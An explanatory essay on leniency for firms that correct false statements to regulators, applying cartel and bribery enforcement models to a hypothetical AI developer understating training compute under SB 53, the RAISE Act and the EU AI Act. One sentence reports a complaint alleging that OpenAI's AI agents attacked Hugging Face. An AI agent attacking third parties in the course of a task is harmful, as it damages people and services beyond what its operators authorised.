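# Leniency for correcting false statements to regulators, and whether it would work for AI licences

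## What leniency programmes offer, and what a false AI licence statement would be

Under a leniency programme, an authority reduces or drops the penalty for a firm that reports its own violation. Competition authorities use these programmes against price-fixing cartels, prosecutors use them against foreign bribery, and export-control, customs and tax offices use them against false or missing filings. Some violations are very hard to detect from outside, so an authority may prefer a confession with a small penalty to a large penalty it never gets to impose. The European Union and California now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and both rely heavily on what those developers tell them. If governments go on to license such models, as some legislators want, the licensing authority will hold statements that it mostly cannot check, some of which will be wrong.

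Suppose an authority licenses large AI models and requires much stricter safety testing for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (the numbers here are invented). An operation is a single addition or multiplication inside a chip, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion of them. Lawmakers use the total, usually called training compute, as a rough stand-in for how capable a model is. A developer declares 9 × 10^25 operations when the true total was 1.6 × 10^26, gets the lighter licence and releases its model. Half a year later, someone in its legal department notices the error. The company can correct the figure or keep quiet. Correcting it means giving the authority proof of a violation that might never have come to light. If the company gains nothing by doing so, keeping quiet looks like the better choice, at least until a whistleblower or an inspector turns up.

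### Terms

The figure of 9 × 10^25 is a false regulatory statement, meaning a materially untrue or misleading statement, or a material omission, in a filing, declaration or application to an authority. The figure is material because it determines which rules apply, unlike a misspelt street name. The letter correcting it would be a self-disclosure, which is a firm's own report of its violation to the authority. Leniency is any reduction of penalty given for self-disclosure, and immunity is leniency that waives the penalty in full.

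Authorities can offer leniency permanently or for a limited time. A standing policy is always open, so a firm deciding whether to misstate its numbers can take the prospect of leniency into account. An amnesty window covers only past conduct, and a firm can't plan around a window nobody has announced, though after two or three windows it will start to expect another.

The best-known programmes are in cartel enforcement, where the first member to confess typically gets immunity and later ones get smaller reductions in their penalties. In foreign bribery cases, the US Justice Department offers companies a way to avoid charges if they disclose, cooperate and repair their controls, usually on condition that they also hand over the profits. The US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of sensitive goods, treats a voluntary disclosure as a reason to cut the penalty, often to only a warning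 letter.

### What a licence application would contain

A frontier AI licence, which a developer would need before training or deploying a highly capable model, is so far only a proposal, and no international AI licence exists. But developers already file or publish most of what a licence application would plausibly ask for, so the application's contents are not hard to guess.

A licence statement would first cover training compute, because that determines who needs a licence. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10^25 operations or when they expect it to. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says the notification must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it. The licence statement would then cover the model's dangerous capabilities, the results of tests for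 them, and the safeguards. California's SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also publish a framework that describes their safeguards and their security against theft of the model.

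The last item would be internal use, meaning what the company does with its models before or without releasing them. Californian law requires a summary of the risks from this every three months. It is probably the hardest item to verify. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal act. It notes that users, journalists and rivals examine a released model, whereas a model that stays inside the company gets no such outside scrutiny. Regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. The two state laws require summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to verify them.

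### Four ways for the number to be wrong

The file can show 9 × 10^25 instead of the correct figure, 1.6 × 10^26, for quite different reasons, and the effect of offering leniency would depend on the reason.

A false statement may be an honest error. A team might miss one data centre when adding up the logs of several, or underestimate the compute behind a service it bought from another company. Some estimating is unavoidable, and 9 × 10^25 is only a tenth below the threshold, so even a modest error can hide the fact that the threshold was crossed. An amnesty can't prompt a firm to correct a mistake it doesn't know about, but it can make the firm less afraid to check.

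A statement can also go out of date, because training may continue after a correct figure is filed. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards a model's total, so the total can only rise. A developer at 9 × 10^25 that adds another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning crosses the threshold without having filed anything untrue. Kwon and Casper found that neither the California nor the New York law defines which changes to an internal system require an updated disclosure between the regular reports. The EU rules require a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what "materially" means.

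A favourable reading of an unclear counting rule is harder to classify, and likely to be common. Suppose the developer's total breaks down as follows:

| Activity | Operations | In the declared figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run of the released model | 7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning afterwards | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training branches that the team tried and abandoned | 3 × 10^25 | No |
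| A separate "teacher" model whose outputs trained the released one | 4 × 10^25 | No |

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which plainly covers the first two rows. The Act does not address abandoned branches or teacher models, and a company lawyer could defend leaving them out.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count all four rows. The first of its seven principles is to count everything a developer spends on a project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. The paper contrasts this with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which recommend counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. Its example of narrow counting is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs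 of under $6 million. That figure could be produced without lying, even though it left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned.

Even their principles leave room for judgement. They would exempt models and datasets that a developer downloads free from others, sensibly, because often nobody can reconstruct what went into making them. But a developer could then publish its own half-finished model, download it again and restart the count from zero, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't penalise caution. Someone would then have to decide which training was only for safety, and the developer will have its own view. They concede that grey areas will remain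 under any standard.

European law has a similar problem. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when a company modifies another's model and cannot know or estimate the original compute, it takes on duties of its own if the modification used a third of the relevant threshold. For the most capable models, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding. According to its *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so a developer may not learn for years whether its reading was right.

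The most useful remedy Casper and colleagues offer is an itemised account in which the developer lists what it counted, what it left out and why. If the developer attached the table above to its application, the authority would see that the teacher model had been left out and could accept or reject that choice. Without the table, the authority sees only a single number and does not know that the developer made a choice.

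The fourth case is a deliberate lie. The developer knows that the rule covers the abandoned branches and omits them anyway, or leaves an entire training run out of the application. A concealed run is a large run that a developer left out of its statements to the authority or misdescribed in them, and an amnesty would mainly be for these. The line between lying and the other cases is not always clear. A company that discovers an honest error and decides to say nothing has started to conceal. A company that lied also has every reason, when it confesses, to present the lie as an aggressive but arguable reading of the rules. In all four cases an outsider sees only a number that is too low, and the difference lies mostly in what people inside the company knew and wrote down at the time.

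### The law in late 2026

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest errors and probably many favourable readings. Penalties apply only to large developers and depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for them.

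This would do little about a training run whose compute is understated. California has no form on which a developer declares its compute, and it is arguable whether a wrong compute figure is a statement "about catastrophic risk". A developer that undercounts its compute never appears to be a frontier developer, and Kwon and Casper point out that the state has no register of who is covered. The Act also offers no reduced penalty for corrections, although a developer that learns more about a safety incident may file an amended report. A court might well treat a prompt correction as making a violation less severe, but a firm deciding whether to confess wants a guarantee.

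New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The Governor signed the New York act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same ban on false statements and the same good-faith exemption as California's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximums in the earlier version were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum penalty in California's bill was also cut from an original $10 million, and the good-faith exemption was added, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

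New York does have something a little like a licence. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years or whenever the information materially changes. If the statement contains false information, the supervising office may, after a hearing, charge the developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the information.

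That daily charge is the closest any of the three laws comes to rewarding a correction, since it stops when the developer corrects the record. It is a weak incentive. Leaving a false statement in place for a thousand days would cost $1 million, for a company that earns at least $500 million a year. Correcting it does not cancel the charges already accrued or the separate penalties. The listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and do not include compute, although the office can ask for more.

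The EU's penalties are much larger. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The grounds include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and negligence is enough, so a careless undercount could draw a fine. The clause on misleading information appears next to the one on answering the Commission's formal requests, and may apply only to those answers. A false notification that the provider sent without being asked could still count as an infringement of the AI Act's other duties.

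In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made to it or under a code of practice. The list does not include self-disclosure, though correcting a false statement early would shorten the infringement, which might reduce the fine somewhat. The omission is odd, because under Article 99 of the same Act, national authorities setting fines are to consider whether the firm itself reported the infringement. Those fines concern AI systems more broadly, and Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* gives €7.5 million as the fixed ceiling for misleading a national authority, with an alternative ceiling based on turnover for companies. European law therefore gives some credit for self-reporting, but not expressly to the developers of the largest models. The Commission's procedural rules for fining those developers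 took effect on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) summarises the rules, including those on access to models, independent experts and time limits, and mentions no leniency procedure.

A developer also has to consider laws that aren't specific to AI. In November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face, the Attorney General of California filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, and its cover page cites the state's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. Leniency from an AI licensing authority would not, by itself, protect a developer from a suit like that, and the plaintiff could use the developer's letter of confession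 as evidence.

The proposal in Congress that comes closest to a licence is far harsher than any of these laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before advanced systems were deployed. He thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, and it has not become law. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists model review, a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break or try to evade the rules, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize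 today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, says the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors' summary has no provision for a company that comes forward voluntarily. Under a law like that, the developer with the understated run would risk its existence by writing to the authority, and its executives would risk prison.

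## When confessing costs less than staying silent

A firm with that much to lose will confess only if it expects silence to cost it more. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modelled this comparison in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, and later work has extended their model. The figures below are invented for illustration and can be read as millions of dollars.

### One violation, one price for confessing

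In the model without leniency, a firm can commit a harmful act that earns it a benefit b. The authority examines a random share p of all firms. An examination always uncovers the truth, and a guilty firm then pays a sanction s. The detection probability, or the chance that a violation comes to light if the firm stays silent, is therefore p. Firms are neutral towards risk, so a 20% chance of paying 100 is as bad as a certain bill of 20. A firm breaks the rule if b is at least ps. With s = 100 and p = 20%, firms that gain 20 or more offend.

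Now the authority offers a lower penalty r to any firm that confesses, and promises not to examine it. An offender confesses if r is at most ps. At r = 15 every offender confesses, and at r = 25 none does. A firm deciding whether to offend expects to face the smaller of r and ps, so it offends if b is at least that amount.

Setting the confession penalty at r = ps, here 20, leaves deterrence unchanged, because the expected penalty for offending is the same as without leniency. A firm that stands to gain 30 still offends, and a firm that stands to gain 10 still doesn't. But the authority examines fewer firms. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 firms offend. Without leniency, the authority examines 200 firms, catches about 60 offenders and collects 6,000. With leniency, all 300 confess and pay 20 each, which also comes to 6,000, and the authority examines only a fifth of the 700 silent firms, or 140,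 which is 60 fewer. If firms dislike risk, the authority can charge a bit more than 20, since they will pay extra to avoid uncertainty.

Oddly, the 700 firms still subject to examination are all innocent. The authority has to keep examining them anyway, because the threat of examination makes guilty firms confess. If p fell to zero, ps would be zero too, and no firm would pay anything to confess. Kaplow and Shavell prove that some positive level of examination is always worthwhile in their scheme, so leniency can make detection cheaper but can't replace it.

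How much a confession saves also depends on how the authority finds violations. When the police already know about a crime and are looking for the culprit, a confession ends the search. When they sit at the roadside watching for speeding cars, a driver's confession saves them almost nothing, since they have to be there for the other drivers. Licence statements are closer to the model's examinations. One developer's correction spares the authority an inspection of that developer and says little about the rest. (A cartel is different, because each member's detection probability also depends on whether another member confesses first.)

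### When the discount is too large

Suppose the authority drops the confession penalty to 5 and changes nothing else. All the offenders still confess, and the programme's statistics look excellent. But any firm that stands to gain between 5 and 20 from the violation, and would have obeyed the rule when the penalty was 20, now offends and confesses. Kaplow and Shavell show that a confession penalty below ps can't be optimal, because the authority could examine fewer firms and still get every confession.

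This damage comes only from discounts that firms expect, so a standing policy can do it and an unforeseen amnesty window can't.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, are much more pessimistic about leniency. They assume that enforcement is too weak to deter misconduct, which stays profitable even after penalties, and that shareholders design managers' pay to maximise profit. Under these assumptions, deep discounts for self-reporting can lead a firm to commit more intense misconduct before it reports, and total harm can rise even if the misconduct ends sooner. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), they prefer mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programmes and properly audited reporting duties, all of which raise p without reducing the penalty for misconduct.

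The two models are compatible. Leniency does no harm to deterrence at r = ps, and Admati and colleagues describe what happens when the authority sets r well below that. The practical question is whether an authority can set r near ps without knowing p. In 1994 Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to get firms to report, while Admati and colleagues think today's are too generous.

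Leniency also lets the firm choose when to report, as CLS Blue Sky Blog notes, and the firm can gain by waiting. Suppose the fine for a firm that stays silent and is caught is 100, and the firm will later learn whether its chance of detection is 10% or 50%, which are equally likely. The average chance is 30%, so the authority sets the penalty for confessing at 30, which looks neutral. But if the firm waits and learns that the chance is 10%, it stays silent and expects to pay 10. If the chance is 50%, it confesses and pays 30. Its average cost is 20, a third less than the 30 it would have faced without leniency. The remedy is to shrink the discount as the evidence builds up. Kaplow and Shavell recommend this for police work, with a large reduction for a suspect who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have almost all of it.

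Firms also differ in how likely they are to be caught. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that the best scheme in this case gets only the violators with a high enough risk of being caught to report. With s = 100 and a confession penalty of 20, a firm with a 40% detection probability confesses and a firm with a 5% probability doesn't. To get the second firm to confess, the authority would have to lower the penalty to 5, and the first firm would then also pay 5 instead of the 40 it expected to pay without leniency. This problem seems to deserve more attention than it usually gets, because an authority would most like to hear about the violations it is least likely to find.

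Violators who don't know they have broken a rule won't confess, whatever the value of r. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that uses a chemical without realising it is a regulated toxic substance.

### Admitting to the smaller violation

A real firm may have committed several violations, or one violation whose size it can understate. It can then try partial disclosure, admitting a smaller violation to hide a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell's second model covers this. It includes several harmful acts, each with its own confession penalty r_i, and the authority may examine firms whether or not they have confessed. s_max is the most the authority can make any firm pay in total, and r_max is the confession penalty for the worst act.

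In the best scheme, a firm that told the truth pays nothing further if the authority examines it. A firm that lied in its confession pays the maximum: the authority adds enough to the confession penalty to bring the total up to s_max. And the authority must examine firms that admit to act i with probability

p_i = (r_max − r_i) / (s_max − r_i)

The formula comes from considering a firm that has committed the worst act but might admit only to act i. This would save it r_max − r_i, but the firm would lose a further s_max − r_i if the authority then examined it. Examinations have to be just frequent enough for the expected loss to equal the saving.

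If s_max = 100, r_max = 20 and r_i = 5, the lying firm saves 15 and risks 95, so the authority has to examine 15/95, or 15.8%, of the firms that make the minor confession. A firm that admits nothing saves 20 and risks 100, so the authority has to examine 20% of the silent firms. The minor confession therefore reduces a firm's chance of being examined by only about a fifth. A confession with a penalty of 10 would reduce that chance to 11.1%, and only a confession to the worst act would reduce it to zero.

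The authority must still investigate some firms that confess, which many officials would find counterintuitive. If it closed the file whenever a firm confessed, every firm guilty of the worst act would admit to the minor one and pay 5, so the expected penalty for the worst act would drop from 20 to 5. A light penalty for lying in a confession is nearly as bad. If a lying firm faced an extra 50 instead of an extra 95, the authority would have to examine 30% of the firms that confess to the minor act, a larger share than it examines among firms that said nothing.

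An authority may find it hard to keep examining confessions. If the scheme works, all the confessions are truthful and examining them turns up nothing, so a busy office will be tempted to stop. The model also assumes that an examination reveals everything, regardless of what the firm has admitted. In practice, inspectors can use a letter about one omitted training run to work out which logs to ask for. Those logs could expose a larger omission, which makes partial disclosure riskier but also gives the firm a reason not to write at all. Or the inspectors might check only the run described in the letter, find that the numbers match, and look no further.

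### Hiding, proof and employees

Firms can spend money to make detection less likely. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that a firm that intends to confess has no need to do this, so an authority can sometimes get the same deterrence with less effort. Suppose the fine is 100, and a firm can cut its chance of detection from 30% to 20% by spending 4 on concealment. Hiding then costs it an expected 24 in total, compared with 30 if it doesn't conceal. The authority can therefore charge up to 24 for a confession without leaving the firm worse off, and the 4 isn't wasted on concealment. An unexpected amnesty window can't achieve this, because the firm has already spent the 4 by the time the window opens and will pay no more than 20 to confess.

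Hiding also complicates the standard advice, shared by Kaplow and Shavell, to set the penalty for silent violators as high as possible. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarises a 1990 model by Malik in which a higher fine gives violators more reason to hide, so the best fine is below the maximum. In the example above, concealment saves the firm 6 when the fine is 100 and 16 when it is 200, so at the higher fine the firm would also pay for more elaborate concealment.

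The standard of proof also limits how high the confession penalty can be. Kaplow and Shavell allow for examinations that clear a guilty firm with probability q0 and condemn an innocent one with probability q1. A demanding standard of proof raises q0 and lowers q1. A guilty firm now confesses only if r is at most p(1 − q0)s. If the authority examines 20% of firms and fails to prove its case against 40% of the guilty ones, the highest workable confession penalty falls from 20 to 12. If the authority keeps the penalty at 20, no firm will confess. Deterrence also falls, and wrongful findings lower it further because a firm that obeys the rule may still be punished. With q1 at 5%, a firm offends if it stands to gain 11 or more. Such errors make every enforcement scheme worse, but Kaplow and Shavell find that they increase the advantage of schemes with self-reporting. The authority needs more examinations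 to deter the same firms, so each confession saves it more.

A developer that has chosen a favourable reading of a counting rule, and whose lawyers give it an even chance of defending its compute total, is in the position of a guilty firm with q0 = 50%. It will pay at most half of what an outright liar would pay to settle the matter. A single confession penalty can't suit both, because one set for the liar will keep this developer quiet, and one low enough for the developer will let the liar settle for less than it would have been willing to pay.

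So far the firm has been a single decision-maker. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) splits it into an employer and an employee. The employee can do something that benefits him but harms the employer and the public, such as skipping a slow safety procedure. The employer can set the employee's pay to prevent this, or tolerate it because prevention costs too much. If employees are risk-neutral, the best scheme gives full immunity to an employee who reports himself and only a reduced penalty to his employer.

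Suppose that a conviction costs the employee 10 and the employer 90, and that the probability of detection is 20%. An employer that tolerates the violation expects to pay 18, and the employee expects to pay 2. Once the employee can get immunity by confessing, he will stay silent only if the employer compensates him for his expected 2, which raises the employer's cost of silence to 20. The authority can therefore charge the employer 20 when the employee confesses, and the employer will still encourage him to do it. Because tolerating violations now costs more, more employers choose to prevent them, even with no additional audits. Immunity also makes the violation more tempting for the employee, and some employers have to pay more to prevent it, but on balance deterrence improves.

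If the employer finds the evidence itself and reports the employee, Angelucci and Han would instead charge the employer 18 and punish the employee in full. They note that American and European programmes do nearly the opposite. A firm's report often protects its employees as well, and schemes for employees who report themselves are rare. Hammond, whom they cite, defended the usual practice in price-fixing cases in 2004. He argued that if the firm's leniency covers everyone, staff have a reason to take a violation to their superiors so that they can all report it together.

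It is unclear how far this applies to a false compute figure. Angelucci and Han assume that the violation hurts the employer, and leave violations that benefit the employer to future research. Understating a training run helps the developer, at least until someone finds out, and the engineer who compiled the total may have been following instructions. Immunity for that engineer would still make silence riskier for the company, but the company could respond by letting fewer people see the full total. Punishing individuals also has limits. Admati and colleagues show that a firm can insure its managers against penalties or compensate them for the risk with a larger share of the profits.

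### Costs the authority can't waive

All of these models let the authority decide what a confession costs. In reality it controls only part of the bill. The collateral cost is what a confession costs beyond the authority's own penalty, for example through private lawsuits, other agencies' actions and lost reputation. Call it k, and suppose that the firm suffers it whenever the violation becomes known, whether through its own letter or through an inspector. Confessing costs r + k for certain. Silence costs s + k, but only with probability p. The firm confesses only if

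r + k ≤ p(s + k)

With s = 100 and p = 20%, a firm with no collateral cost will pay up to 20 to confess. If k is 10, it will pay up to 12. If k is 25, it will confess only in return for full immunity. If k is 50, even full immunity isn't enough, because confessing would still cost the firm 50, while the expected cost of silence is 30. Immunity doesn't remove k, which a silent firm will probably never have to pay. The lower p is, the smaller the collateral cost needed to keep the firm silent.

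| Detection probability | Largest collateral cost at which full immunity still produces a confession (s = 100) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 11.1 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 100 |

NYU's *Assessing the Fraud Section's FCPA Pilot Program* applies similar reasoning to the US Justice Department's foreign-bribery cases. It compares firms that disclose with firms that stay silent and cooperate only after the government catches them. It argues that the gap between their penalties must be at least as large as the extra risk of detection and sanction that disclosure creates. The simple formula omits discounts for late cooperation, which weaken the incentive to confess early. If a firm can wait until it is caught and then earn a 50% discount by cooperating, the true value of s is 50, not 100. At p = 20% and k = 10, the most it would pay to confess early falls from 12 to 2.

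It is hard to say how large k is in practice. In *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, the law firm Steptoe says that internal investigations regularly cost millions of dollars and that the collateral consequences can exceed the penalty itself, particularly in sanctions and export-control matters. Lawyers who defend companies have some reason to stress these costs, but they also see what companies pay.

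The collateral cost, k, can also differ between a firm that confesses and one that the authority catches. A scandal that breaks in the press may do a firm more damage than a correction it files itself. If k is 20 for a firm that confesses and 60 for one that is caught, silence costs an expected 32 at p = 20%, and the firm will pay up to 12 to confess. But k can be higher for a firm that confesses, because a confession gives plaintiffs a signed account of the violation, whereas a firm that has been caught can still contest the facts.

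When p is low and k is high, the authority could raise the penalty for silence, but the penalty needed quickly becomes unrealistic. With p = 5% and k = 50, even full immunity would work only if the penalty were at least 950. Under California's maximum of $1 million per violation, a firm with a collateral cost of just over $1 million would stay silent even if it thought it had a 50% chance of being caught. Lawmakers could instead reduce k, such as by barring plaintiffs from using the confession in court or binding other agencies to the same deal, though the people harmed by the violation would bear some of the cost. The authority could even pay firms to confess. Kaplow and Shavell observe that rewards for truthful reports could improve results in their model, but they rule them out as contrary to actual practice. A payment of 20 would be just enough for the firm above with k = 50 and p = 20%,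 but a firm with no collateral cost could break the rule, confess and keep the money.

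## How cartel leniency makes firms race to report first

Fixing prices takes more than one firm, so the other members of a firm's cartel know about the agreement and can usually prove it. Staying silent protects the firm only if they stay silent too. Competition authorities make silence riskier by giving the first firm to report far more leniency than the second.

### From the first call to immunity

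In the United States the process starts with a marker, which holds a firm's place in line while it gathers evidence. To get one under the Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, the firm's lawyer must name the client, report some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation and describe the general nature of the conduct. The lawyer must also identify the product or industry precisely enough for officials to check whether leniency is still available. While one firm holds the marker, no other member of the same cartel can get one. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Daniel Glad, who leads the Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, urged companies to ask for a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they finish an internal investigation.

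Once the firm has supplied enough information, the Department's Antitrust Division issues a conditional leniency letter. To keep its immunity, the firm must make a full confession as a company, not just through a few employees, and cooperate throughout the investigation. It must also do its best to compensate the victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. The Division normally issues the final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions of the other cartel members have ended.

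This order of events discourages partial disclosure. A firm that admits to fixing the price of one product but hides that it fixed another risks losing its immunity until the final letter arrives. Meanwhile, the other cartel members have a strong reason to tell prosecutors what the first firm left out, because they want something to offer. If the offender had acted alone, the authority would have to find the omission through its own inspections, as in Kaplow and Shavell's second model.

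The EU has a similar system. An applicant for a marker must give its name and address, the other parties, the products and territories affected, and the cartel's nature and estimated duration, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Adopts New Leniency Framework*. The European Commission grants markers at its discretion and sets a deadline for the remaining evidence. For example, Panasonic applied for one on 4 October 2013 over a cartel in capacitors, components that store electrical energy, according to a later ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021). A firm can first discuss an application without naming itself or its industry.

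The first firm to bring the European Commission enough information to open an investigation pays no fine. According to the Commission's *Leniency*, later firms get a reduction if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. The next firm gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the one after that 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%. If each fine were €100 million, the second firm would pay €50 million to €70 million and the fourth at least €80 million. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Revised EU Leniency Notice*, documents written during the cartel generally count for more than statements prepared afterwards, but firms and the Commission have both found it extremely difficult to judge what adds enough value.

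American policy has no such scale. A firm that reports itself but doesn't meet the conditions for leniency can't get a declination, and can usually hope for no more than a smaller fine in a plea agreement.

### How the rules changed

The Justice Department started its leniency programme in 1978, rewrote it in 1993 and added a policy for individuals in 1994 (Hammond and Barnett, 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program*). The 1978 version left the decision to prosecutors, so a firm couldn't know whether confessing would get it leniency. The department's 1993 *Corporate Leniency Policy* promised leniency to any firm that met six conditions before an investigation began. It also let firms apply after an investigation had begun.

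The Division still offers both routes. Type A leniency is for a firm that reports before the Division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. Type B is for a firm that reports too late for Type A but is still the first to qualify, provided the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict the firm and decides that leniency would not be unfair to others. The difference matters to the people deciding whether to report, because individuals face up to ten years in prison for price-fixing. Type A protects all current directors, officers and employees who cooperate, while under Type B the Division decides whom to protect.

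Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, describe that year's changes to the leniency policy as the first since 1993. The most important change, announced in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*, requires a company seeking leniency to report promptly after discovering the violation. Previously, a firm that discovered it belonged to a cartel had to end its own part promptly, but it could wait to confess until a rival seemed likely to. Now it can lose immunity if it delays, even if it is still the first to report. But a firm that has already waited too long may decide it has nothing left to gain by confessing. Under the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy*, later rule changes don't affect existing applicants, because the Antitrust Division judges each application under the version in force when the firm received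 its marker.

The EU took longer to offer firms the same certainty. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* (1996) offered the first firm to report a fine reduction of 75% to 100%, so full immunity was not guaranteed. It excluded firms that had instigated the cartel or played a determining role in it. The 2002 notice set clearer conditions for full immunity and dropped the exclusion of instigators. The 2006 notice, which is still in force, introduced the marker and specified the information that an applicant must supply. It also created a procedure to protect companies' confessions, as the European Commission's *Commission adopts revised Leniency Notice to reward companies that report cartels* (2006) explained.

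The two systems still differ on ringleaders. The European Competition Network's model programme for national authorities (2012) denies immunity only to firms that coerced others, and even those firms can earn a reduced fine. American policy also excludes a firm that was clearly the leader or originator of the cartel. That seems fair, but it means the other members needn't worry that the leader will get immunity before they do.

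### Two firms and one marker

Suppose two firms have colluded to fix prices. Each faces a fine of $100 million and would owe its customers $30 million in damages, though these amounts are again invented. If neither firm reports, there is a 10% chance that the cartel is detected. The first firm to report gets full immunity from the fine but still pays the damages.

Let q be the chance that the rival reports. If it does, a silent firm pays 130. If it doesn't, the silent firm pays 130 with a probability of 10%, or 13 on average. The expected cost of silence is therefore

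130q + 13(1 − q) = 13 + 117q

Reporting first costs 30. Staying silent has the same expected cost when q, the chance that the rival reports, is 17/117, so a firm should report once it thinks that chance is more than about 15%.

If the firm had no rival, q would be zero and the firm would stay silent, since 13 is less than 30. With a rival, the authority can get a confession without raising the fine or the detection probability if the firms distrust each other enough.

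If each firm is confident that the other will stay silent, neither reports, and each pays 13 on average. If each suspects the other, both rush to the authority, even if the suspicion is baseless. Larger cartels are more vulnerable to this suspicion. A firm with four rivals, each with an independent 4% chance of reporting, already has reason to report first.

The example leaves out the profit a firm loses when it ends the cartel. If the firm expects another 20 in profit from a surviving cartel, the threshold for q rises from 15% to 26%. The example also ignores the possibility that both firms call on the same morning. If that might happen, and each has an even chance of being first, reporting costs 30 + 50q and the threshold is 25%. Both corrections make silence more attractive, but neither removes the incentive to report first.

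Changes in the rules can have larger effects:

| Change to the example | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting first | Firm reports if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 + 117q | 30 | 15% |
| Both firms pay triple damages | 19 + 171q | 90 | 42% |
| Triple damages, but only 30 for the first to report | 19 + 171q | 30 | 6% |
| The second to report gets half off its fine | 13 + 67q | 30 | 25% |
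| Detection probability falls to 5% | 6.5 + 123.5q | 30 | 19% |
| Detection probability rises to 50% | 65 + 65q | 30 | Reports at any q |

### Damages and second cartels

American law lets a cartel's victims sue for three times their losses, and each member can be liable for the harm done by the whole cartel. Without relief, confessing is therefore very expensive (see the second row of the table). In 2004 Congress limited a successful leniency applicant's liability to single damages on its own sales if it helps the plaintiffs, while the other members still owe triple. This relief lowers the threshold from 42% to 6%, well below where it would be if everyone paid single damages, because now it is mostly the firms that stay silent that risk large damages.

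The EU has no triple damages, but a 2014 directive gives the immune firm similar protection. The firm normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. Other victims can claim from it only if they can't get full compensation from the rest of the cartel. Courts also can't order anyone to hand over the firm's leniency statement. Lawmakers can use rules like these to reduce a firm's exposure to damages claims when it confesses. Victims bear some of the risk, although many would never have learned that they had a claim without the confession.

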